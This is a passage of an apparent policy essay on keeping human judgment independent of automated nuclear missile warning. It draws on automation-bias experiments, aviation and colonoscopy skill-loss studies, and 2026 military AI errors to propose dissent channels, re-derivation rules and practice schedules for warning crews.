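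A dissent channel must also cover events that a crew or a program dismisses, since these produce no report to dissent from. An officer who thinks the software has wrongly discarded a track should be able to send it to a second center without asking permission. This would produce more false alarms, so the second center would need enough people to check the tracks before alerting senior commanders.

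For strategic warning, the dissenting team could attach a paragraph to the assessment. The Iraq estimate suggests that this paragraph should appear beside the main judgment, name the team and give its reason for dissenting, and that every shorter version should do the same.

### Could visible disagreement delay a real response?

The main objection is that a president with a few minutes to decide needs a clear assessment. If four centers each had a 5 percent chance of missing a real attack, and their errors were independent, at least one would dissent in nearly one attack out of five. The president might spend the remaining time asking why. An enemy might also cause a dissent by deceiving or disabling one center. Commanders might come to treat agreement as a condition for acting, which would let any one center block a response.

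These are serious risks, and part of the answer is to let dissenters state their view without giving them a veto. NORAD's commander would still make the overall assessment, and the conference script could allow only a few seconds for each line. If the president wanted to hear more, the commander could first ask the dissenting center what it had seen that the others had not.

The stronger reply is that hiding the disagreement would make the evidence look better than it is. Assume there are three independent centers with the 5 percent error rates used earlier, and a 1 percent chance of attack before they report. If all three report an attack, the chance rises to 99 percent. If one dissents, it rises only to 16 percent.

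One center's dissent matters less when the centers rely on the same software. If that software gives all three the same answer on half of events, the chance that an attack is real is only 27 percent when they all agree, compared with 16 percent when one dissents. A report that shows the centers' confidence but not what they have in common could still give leaders false assurance.

Disagreement between command posts' displays helped officers catch a false alarm in June 1980. It is harder to predict how a frightened president would respond to a split report. Commanders could test this in exercises, using both real and false simulated attacks, by giving some participants a split report and others a single assessment. They should record how long each group takes and how often it responds wrongly. If split reports cause long delays without reducing mistakes, the commander could read out only the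 strongest dissent and keep the full report on the display.

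## Can people independently re-derive what a machine has concluded?

A warning report that gives each center a separate line is only as good as the judgments it lists. Re-derivation keeps a crew from simply repeating the software's answer, because people first reach their own from the underlying data. People can re-derive many of the judgments in nuclear warning, but not all. It is harder to decide what should happen when a person disagrees with a machine that is usually right.

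### Approval, review and re-derivation

Suppose software reports a missile heading for Alaska. An officer can approve the report for release, or review it by checking the software's reasons for flaws. The officer can also use the sensor data to work out what the object is and where it is going before looking at the software's conclusion.

| Kind of check | What the person starts with | What the person produces | What the check can easily miss |
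|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine's conclusion | Permission to act on it | Any error that looks plausible |
| Review | The conclusion and the evidence offered for it | An objection, or none | Evidence the machine left out |
| Re-derivation | The question and the raw data | A separate answer | Faults in the data, and mistakes that people and machines share |

Promises to keep a human "in the loop" rarely specify whether that person will approve the machine's conclusion or re-derive it independently. A warning center can't tell from its files whether officers who approve reports add anything. When officers re-derive the answer themselves, the center can count how often they are right and the machine is wrong, and how often the reverse happens.

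### A rule for a warning center

The center should first list the judgments that people will re-derive independently, because they can't redo all of them. For a missile alert, these might be whether the satellites show a launch and whether the radars show an object where that launch would have put it. For strategic warning, one might be whether an adversary's missile submarines have left port. The list should also include some tracks that the software dismissed, since no later reviewer would otherwise see them. The Space Force gives a figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month, so reworking 20 dismissed tracks a day would cover about a tenth of those events.

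An officer who is re-deriving the software's conclusion should get the raw data through a path that bypasses the software. The display should leave out the software's labels, rankings and confidence scores, and the officer should be asked "What is this?" instead of being told "Confirm that this is a missile." Even then, an officer who receives a track only after an alarm can guess that the software flagged it. Mixing in routine and dismissed tracks would remove most of that hint.

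The officer then records an answer and a level of confidence, and the system locks both before showing what the software concluded. This need not delay an alarm, because the software's warning can go to everyone else immediately while one officer works at a console that withholds it. In a small room, that officer would soon guess the software's conclusion from the noise, so the console should be somewhere else.

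Finally, the center compares the two answers. If they differ, the center should not automatically accept either one. A third person sees both answers and examines the evidence on which they conflict. If there is no time for that, the report includes both answers. The locked answer stays on file even if the officer later changes their mind.

In a large apparent attack, the officer could rework only a sample of the tracks. If half the tracks were false, checking a random ten would almost certainly expose the fault, because the chance that all ten would be genuine is about one in 1,000. If only 5 percent were false, all ten would be genuine about 60 percent of the time, and the check would miss the fault.

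### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

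The analyst who wrote the report worked at Special Operations Command and used AI twice, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account. First, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI format the findings as a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was actually carrying.

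Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the incident in full. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

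Little else is public about how officials caught the error, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how they did. It is unclear who decided to look, why they did so only at the last moment, or whether any procedure required it. Their check resembles re-derivation in one important way, because they went back to the evidence instead of rereading the finished report. The report may have given them little reason for doubt, since it looked like any other.

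A re-derivation rule would have suited this case well because the operation depended on one judgment about what the ship was carrying. A second analyst could have judged the cargo from the manifest and the signals intelligence before anyone prepared a boarding party. The rule would also have had to forbid that analyst from asking a chatbot first, since the same error might have recurred and been mistaken for confirmation. CNN found no single standard in the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

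Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". If a report stated which steps software performed, its readers would at least know what to check.

### What changed in Maven after the Minab strike

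On February 28, 2026, the first day of the same war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, although news organizations cite American officials confirming that US forces were involved. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November (O'Connor, 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

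American forces chose targets that day with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. How much AI contributed to the error is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls its role unclear, and sources quoted in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blame people. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that the Pentagon's investigators found several causes, including old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

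According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had correctly flagged changes in 2019 at the site, which the United States had listed as a naval facility. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

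The reported remedy relies heavily on software. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a Yeshiva World article based on Bloomberg's coverage, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases, and commanders still decide what to strike.

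Automated re-review is worth having because it can cover every target without fatigue, and a comparison with a public map might have flagged the school. But it is still review, done by the same system that helps produce the recommendation. People would have to follow up the flags with recent evidence. An analyst who re-derived the Minab target from seven-year-old images could easily have reached the same wrong answer, so a re-derivation rule should require the date of each piece of evidence.

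The speed of the campaign made human checking difficult but perhaps not impossible. Maven, which more than 100,000 people now use, helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If re-deriving the key judgment took an hour per target, 43 analysts working eight-hour days could have done it, and at four hours per target about 170 could. But the military would need that many trained targeting analysts, and Shanahan, who once led the Maven program, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

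Both cases are conventional, and neither involved missile warning or a decision to use nuclear weapons. In both, people had far more time to check than a missile alert allows, so the cases are closer to strategic warning.

### Does it matter who answers first?

Experiments in medicine give the clearest evidence that seeing a machine's answer changes a person's judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings incorrect.

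| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The last column, the difference between the two scores, can be read as the fraction of images on which radiologists copied the AI. This assumes that they judged the rest independently, with the same accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. On that assumption, even the most experienced group copied the AI on 37 percent of images. With that much copying, the two judges in the earlier example, who each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless events, would both raise one on about 2 percent of these events instead of 0.25 percent. Warning officers may copy more or less than radiologists do, and a center could measure this with the same kind of test.

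Having people answer first reduces the copying, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists evaluate cases either with the AI's answer shown from the start or after recording a provisional answer of their own. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People may become attached to an answer they have already given, which is a good reason to refer such disagreements to someone else.

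In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A warning center that chose a new display by how much officers liked it could easily pick one that does less to keep them from accepting wrong suggestions.

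More capable models have not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose suggestions contained no deliberate errors.

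Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes two studies from that year on reliance on chatbots more generally. Wharton researchers found that people who use chatbots spend less and less time scrutinizing the results, which they called "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton experiment, a popular chatbot's default behavior made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who talks a problem over with a chatbot before recording an answer might thus report high confidence that reflects the conversation more than the evidence.

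People who record their own answer before seeing the machine's may be nearly as accurate as those who see the machine's first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a specially designed AI system. They scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when they gave theirs first, and 75 percent with ordinary reference tools. The difference between 85 and 82 percent was not statistically significant. If this holds in a warning center, having an officer lock in an answer before seeing the machine's would preserve an independent judgment with little loss of accuracy, and commanders could still see what the officer thought afterward.

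### When the machine is more accurate

The same trial raises doubts about whether people can usefully check machines, because the AI working alone scored 90 percent. Although that was not significantly better than the clinicians' score with AI, there is no evidence that the clinicians added anything.

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

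Assessing a warning is a decision, and on ordinary days software may well make it better than an officer would. If so, letting officers overrule the software would cause mistakes. But most of these experiments measured what people decided after seeing the AI's answer, whereas re-derivation uses the person's answer to find events that need another look.

Suppose the software is wrong on 2 percent of events and an officer on 10 percent, with independent errors (the rates are invented). Both are wrong on 0.2 percent of events, and they disagree on 11.6 percent. Always using the officer's answer when they disagree raises the error rate from 2 percent to 10, while always using the software's leaves it at 2 percent and gives the officer no effect. The software is right in 84 percent of the disagreements, so sending them to a third person helps only if that person is right more often than the software.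 A third person who settles 95 percent of them correctly would cut the overall error rate to about 0.8 percent, but one who settles 70 percent correctly would raise it to 3.7 percent.

A center can therefore test whether its rule is useful by recording which side was right in each disagreement and how well the third person resolved it. If the third person does worse than the center would by always accepting the software's conclusion, the center should change the procedure or stop using it for that kind of event.

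Defenders of human checking reply that averages are misleading here because nuclear attacks and strange false alarms are so rare that software has almost no examples to learn from. They add that people can bring in knowledge from outside the sensor network. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military understanding that an AI system may lack.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' judgments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the image. The researchers concluded that, unless people could correct these mistakes,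 it would usually be best to assign each case to either a person or the AI. This is some evidence for having someone other than the person who made a judgment combine it with the machine's answer.

Military software has also done much worse in unfamiliar conditions. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather (Military Times). An experimental Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. These figures are old, and today's software may be far better. They also do not include human accuracy in bad weather.

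Evidence from actual operations is weaker still. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, though many other things could have caused the rise. Laboratory tests in which AI beat people are not enough reason to assume that a military program is more accurate than its operators.

However, people's advantage with rare events is easy to exaggerate. Officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, and several people looked at the Minab site without correcting its record. People can contribute wider knowledge, such as that a navy tests missiles in a certain area or that a war would not begin with two missiles. A general AI model can use much of this knowledge too, if someone gives it access. The stronger reason to keep people is that they may make different mistakes from machines,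 and only testing both on the same cases can establish whether they do.

Even if people do better than the software on strange events, they should not replace it on every event. Suppose one event in 1,000 is of a new kind, on which the software is wrong 50 percent of the time and an officer 20 percent. On all other events, the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the officer 5 percent. Using the officer's answer for every event would add about 40 errors per 1,000 events and prevent 0.3. That would be worthwhile only if an error on a new kind of event did more than 130 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event. A missed attack could be that harmful, but re-derivation avoids this tradeoff because the officer's answer only prompts a second look.

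The officers also need to work from raw data often enough to stay good at it. Defense One (2026) reports a concern that AI tools discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods they need to spot rare exceptions.

### When there is nothing to recompute

People have no practical way to re-derive some of a machine's conclusions. Suppose a missile leaves a trace on each sensor that is too faint to notice, and fusion software detects the missile by adding the traces together. An officer who checks each display in turn will read them all correctly and still wrongly report no missile. A rule that treated that report as strong evidence against the software would compound the error.

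The officer can sometimes test a prediction instead. The software can predict where the missile, if real, will be in three minutes and which radar should detect it. Another person can use the laws of motion to check whether the prediction makes sense, then watch that radar. This check may take longer than a missile alert allows, and it cannot work where there is no radar coverage. If the center has kept the raw data, a second program simple enough for an engineer to follow might also confirm the result.

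A language model that has read thousands of intelligence reports poses a similar problem. An analyst can ask it for the few passages its conclusion depends on and read them in the original reports. Doing so might have exposed the error about the cargo ship. But those passages would not show what the model had overlooked, so the analyst would also have to search separately for evidence against the conclusion, without using the model to choose the search terms or rank the results.

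Shanahan warned in September 2026 that the most advanced models bring a danger he called "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious than automation bias and potentially more dangerous. He was concerned that AI would shape what commanders believe to be true. An officer with automation bias has evidence against the machine's answer and fails to use it, so training or a better display might help. But if AI has selected, summarized and ranked everything the officer reads, even a careful skeptic may find nothing that contradicts the machine's answer.

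Re-deriving a conclusion in that situation helps little unless people have received some evidence by another route. In 1979 and 1980, officers had direct feeds from the sensors. Strategic warning needs an equivalent, such as a few analysts who read a random selection of original reports every day before any software has filtered them. These analysts would see only a small part of the intelligence and usually know less than colleagues who use AI, but they might notice that the summaries were leaving something out.

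If nobody can repeat the software's analysis or test a prediction from it, the warning report should label the conclusion as the software's alone. A commander should then count it as a single assessment, no matter how many officers have signed it.

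## Can people keep skills that automation normally exercises?

Officers can re-derive an assessment only if they can still read raw data, and they get less practice as software does more of the reading. Evidence from aviation and industry suggests that people can keep well-learned manual skills for years with little practice, but that their ability to diagnose problems fades sooner. Attention can slip as soon as a machine takes over monitoring.

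### Three kinds of loss

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over is usually harder than the routine work because something has already gone wrong, and the operator no longer does that routine work to stay in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

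Hand skill is one of three things operators can lose. A practiced operator can move a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After years of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from a fault or from their own adjustments.

Another skill is diagnosis, which means knowing how a system behaves well enough to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they can't recall it quickly unless they use it often. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute for this practice.

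The last is alertness. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

For a warning officer, hand skill means calling up a sensor's direct feed smoothly. Diagnostic skill means realizing that radars should have detected the missiles by now if the attack were real. Alertness means noticing a track that the software did not flag. The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 relied mainly on diagnostic skill.

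Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Military officers change posts every few years, so a warning center could lose its experience of manual work within one or two rotations after new software arrived.

### Two crashes and the rules on manual flying

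On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings could no longer hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reports that they also wanted instructors to surprise trainees.

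On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low at San Francisco and hit a seawall, killing three people. The pilot was making a visual approach without the usual radio signal for the correct angle of descent, which he had never done in a 777 outside a simulator, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and judged that he was experienced but lacked critical flying skills. In a letter to the airline, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board called for more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

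These accidents strengthened an existing campaign. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had found an increase in manual handling errors in its flight data. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), issued six months before the Asiana crash, encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The FAA had also been working since 2008 on a training rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, which it issued in November 2013. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the part on stalls and other rare emergencies. In 2022 the FAA added longer guidance, *Flightpath Management*.

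| FAA document | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alert, January 2013 | No | Hand-flying in training and on ordinary flights |
| Training rule, November 2013 | Yes | Simulator practice in rare emergencies and hand-flown departures and arrivals |
| Advisory circular, November 2022 | No | Hand-flying, monitoring and unexpected training scenarios |

The rule's current text, *Pilots* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires airline pilots to practice in an advanced simulator every 24 months. This practice includes full stalls, slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from "upsets", when an aircraft has tilted or pitched far outside its normal range. Pilots must also practice recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

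Hand-flying on ordinary flights is still recommended but not required. The FAA urges airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals manually, and sometimes entire flights, but leaves the choice to the captain. It advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also cautions that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that good performance may not reflect their real skill. It adds that accident reports show a pattern of weak cognitive skills leading to manual-flying errors in abnormal events.

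### Which skills airline pilots kept

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested hand skills and thinking skills separately. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 hours of experience, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived. Only two of the 16 said they sometimes practiced with all the aids off, yet most made few serious errors when they had to fly that way. One of the worst results came with partial automation, when pilots held the controls but followed steering cues from a computer. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 chances with the cues on and two of 32 with them off. The researchers thought that hand-flying to a computer's cues probably didn't give pilots enough practice to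 stay good at reading their instruments.

Pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one pilot made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. They could still tune the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

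The researchers also secretly switched off the system that announces instrument failures, then caused three failures.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
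| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but about a third did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with the good ones elsewhere in the cockpit. In a warning center, comparing sources is the most important check to preserve as automation grows. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. The researchers suggested this might be because airlines practice only a few familiar failures.

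Alertness seems to be part of the explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when it did not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). That fits the idea that following along with the automation preserves skills, though weaker pilots might also be the ones whose minds wander more.

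The study had only 16 volunteers and no earlier tests of them, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. The copilot had also been told not to point out problems, so the pilots had less help than on a real flight. But the study's main result agrees with a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

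### Practice in nuclear plants and at sea

Process industries cannot easily let operators switch off the automation for practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators if managers found that idea laughable. A crude simulator can teach the basics of how a process behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers should therefore teach general ways of solving problems, using events that they know about and the trainees do not. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

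American nuclear plants use both methods. To keep a license active, operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. They must also practice a long list of operations and fault responses, some every year and others every two years. The list includes starting the reactor, changing its power under manual control, and responding to leaks and loss of electricity. Operators can use a simulator to practice anything they have not done at the plant, and they take an operating test every year. Many plants rotate their crews so that each spends about one week in five or six in training, far more time than airline pilots must spend in simulators. It is hard to measure how much the drills help because every plant must hold them, which leaves no undrilled group for comparison.

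In the 2000s the US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to find a ship's position from the stars, because satellite navigation had made it unnecessary. By 2015 the Naval Academy had begun teaching the skill again, mainly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. A star sight is typically accurate to within a mile or two, compared with a few meters for a satellite fix, but jamming cannot affect it. The Navy's reversal is good evidence that a less accurate method can be worth keeping if it fails for different reasons. It is weaker evidence that a few lessons keep the method usable, since a navigator who last took a star sight at the academy may be very slow years later.

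### Does AI erode skill?

The most cited evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

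| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill.

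But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time on each examination, which the researchers had no data to check.

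The last row of the table is another reason for caution. AI raised detection by about 8 points in earlier trials, yet here doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they previously had without it. Either their own performance had fallen too far for the AI to make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The five women among the doctors also account for roughly two-thirds of the drop, and their unusually high starting rate of 37.5 percent might have fallen somewhat anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

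If the decline was real, lost alertness explains it better than forgetting. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognize an adenoma, especially while still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

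Later evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Another 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports a prospective trial in which AI neither improved nor reduced doctors' skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. It seems more likely than not that heavy use of AI makes some people less attentive when they work without it, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

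The Polish clinics are relevant to warning centers because they happened to have regular days without AI, the obvious remedy for skill loss. If AI caused the decline, those days did not prevent it. However, the doctors did not get a score after each examination showing what they had missed.

### A practice schedule for warning crews

Warning officers could work from raw data for part of every shift, at a separate console that hides the software's conclusions. Two half-hour sessions would stay within the limit on human attention that Bainbridge described and take about 8 percent of a 12-hour shift. Confirming tracks that the software has highlighted should not count as practice, for the same reason that following a computer's steering cues did little to maintain the pilots' skills.

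The exercises should differ according to the skill the center wants to preserve.

| Skill | Exercise | What the center scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Call up the direct feeds after the main display fails | Time taken and steps missed |
| Diagnosis | Explain an odd pattern, such as launches on one sensor only | Whether the officer compared sources, found the cause and gave a sound reason |
| Alertness | Find real launches in recorded data without labels | Launches found and false reports |

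The alertness exercise can use real events instead of invented attacks, because satellites record many tests and space launches and the center knows afterward which were real. Diagnosis requires synthetic events because real faults are too rare. Officers should know that a session may contain synthetic events, but not when they will appear or what they will be. Instructors should keep writing new ones so that crews don't memorize a short list. Officers should learn the right answers at the end of the session, while they still remember their reasoning.

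Too many synthetic attacks would teach officers to expect alarms to be real. If one practice event in five were an attack, an alarm from an officer with the 5 percent error rates used earlier would be right 83 percent of the time, but the same alarm on a calm night would almost certainly be false. Most practice events should therefore be harmless oddities or equipment faults. Officers should report what each sensor shows and what would explain it, with the probability of an attack treated as a separate question.

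Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. An officer who distrusts good software may redo all its work and have less time for everything else. Using synthetic faults only on the practice console largely avoids this, since officers would know that the live software still fails at its usual rate.

Scores would measure the center's performance more precisely than any one officer's. An officer who faced four synthetic events a month and diagnosed 80 percent of them correctly would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points after a year. For 50 such officers together, the margin would be less than 2 points, small enough to notice a decline after a software update. Individual scores would be too imprecise to use in deciding promotions, and using them that way would also give officers a reason to share the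 answers, as happened among the Air Force's missile launch crews.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The FAA's objection to unsupported quotas applies here, but a warning center has a better reason than an airline to set a minimum, because an officer with good software might never need the raw data on an ordinary shift, while a pilot usually handles the controls on takeoff and landing. The center could start by randomly assigning half its officers to two practice sessions per shift and the rest to one, then compare their scores after six months.

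### Keeping synthetic attacks out of the live system

Realistic practice data can cause the kind of false alarm it is meant to prepare people for, as happened at NORAD in 1979. Labeling each synthetic track as a test is a weak protection, because software can lose the label when it converts or merges data, and the track will then look real. If the live system instead discards everything with a test label, an enemy who learned to forge the label could hide a real attack.

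Physical separation is safer. The practice console can receive recordings from the live system through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Instructors add the synthetic events on the practice side, which has no line to the command posts, so neither an officer's mistake nor a software fault can send them a practice warning.

The live consoles should never show synthetic attacks, even in a surprise drill. If they sometimes did, officers would have to spend part of a real alert wondering whether it was an exercise. On September 11, 2001, when air traffic controllers called a NORAD center for help with a hijacked airliner, the person who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". The question took only seconds, but officers have few seconds to spare during a missile warning, and one who wrongly assumed a drill might not ask. Under this rule, the center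 can't use surprise fake attacks to measure how alert its officers are on live watch. It has to check whether they noticed real launches that the software found.

Larger exercises, involving NORAD and the people who join its conferences, need a separate network and crews who are not on watch. These exercises cannot show whether the live displays and circuits would work in an attack, so technicians have to test those separately, using messages that nobody could mistake for a warning.

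## What did the shift technical advisor add to nuclear control rooms?

With practice, officers can stay able to read raw data, but in a real alert they may be too busy sending reports to look at it. American nuclear plants faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made them add a shift technical advisor, an engineer who, in an emergency, works out what is wrong and advises the supervisor rather than operating equipment. Simulator tests have not shown that advisors make crews perform better overall, perhaps because crews tend to use the advisor as an extra operator.

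### How operators misread Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. An indicator light went out, so the operators believed the valve had closed, but the light responded to the signal sent to the valve, not to its position.

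Cooling water kept escaping, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators had no direct measure of how much water was in the reactor. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. Because the valve above it was open, that level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the tank, so they cut back the emergency pumps. Later they turned off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

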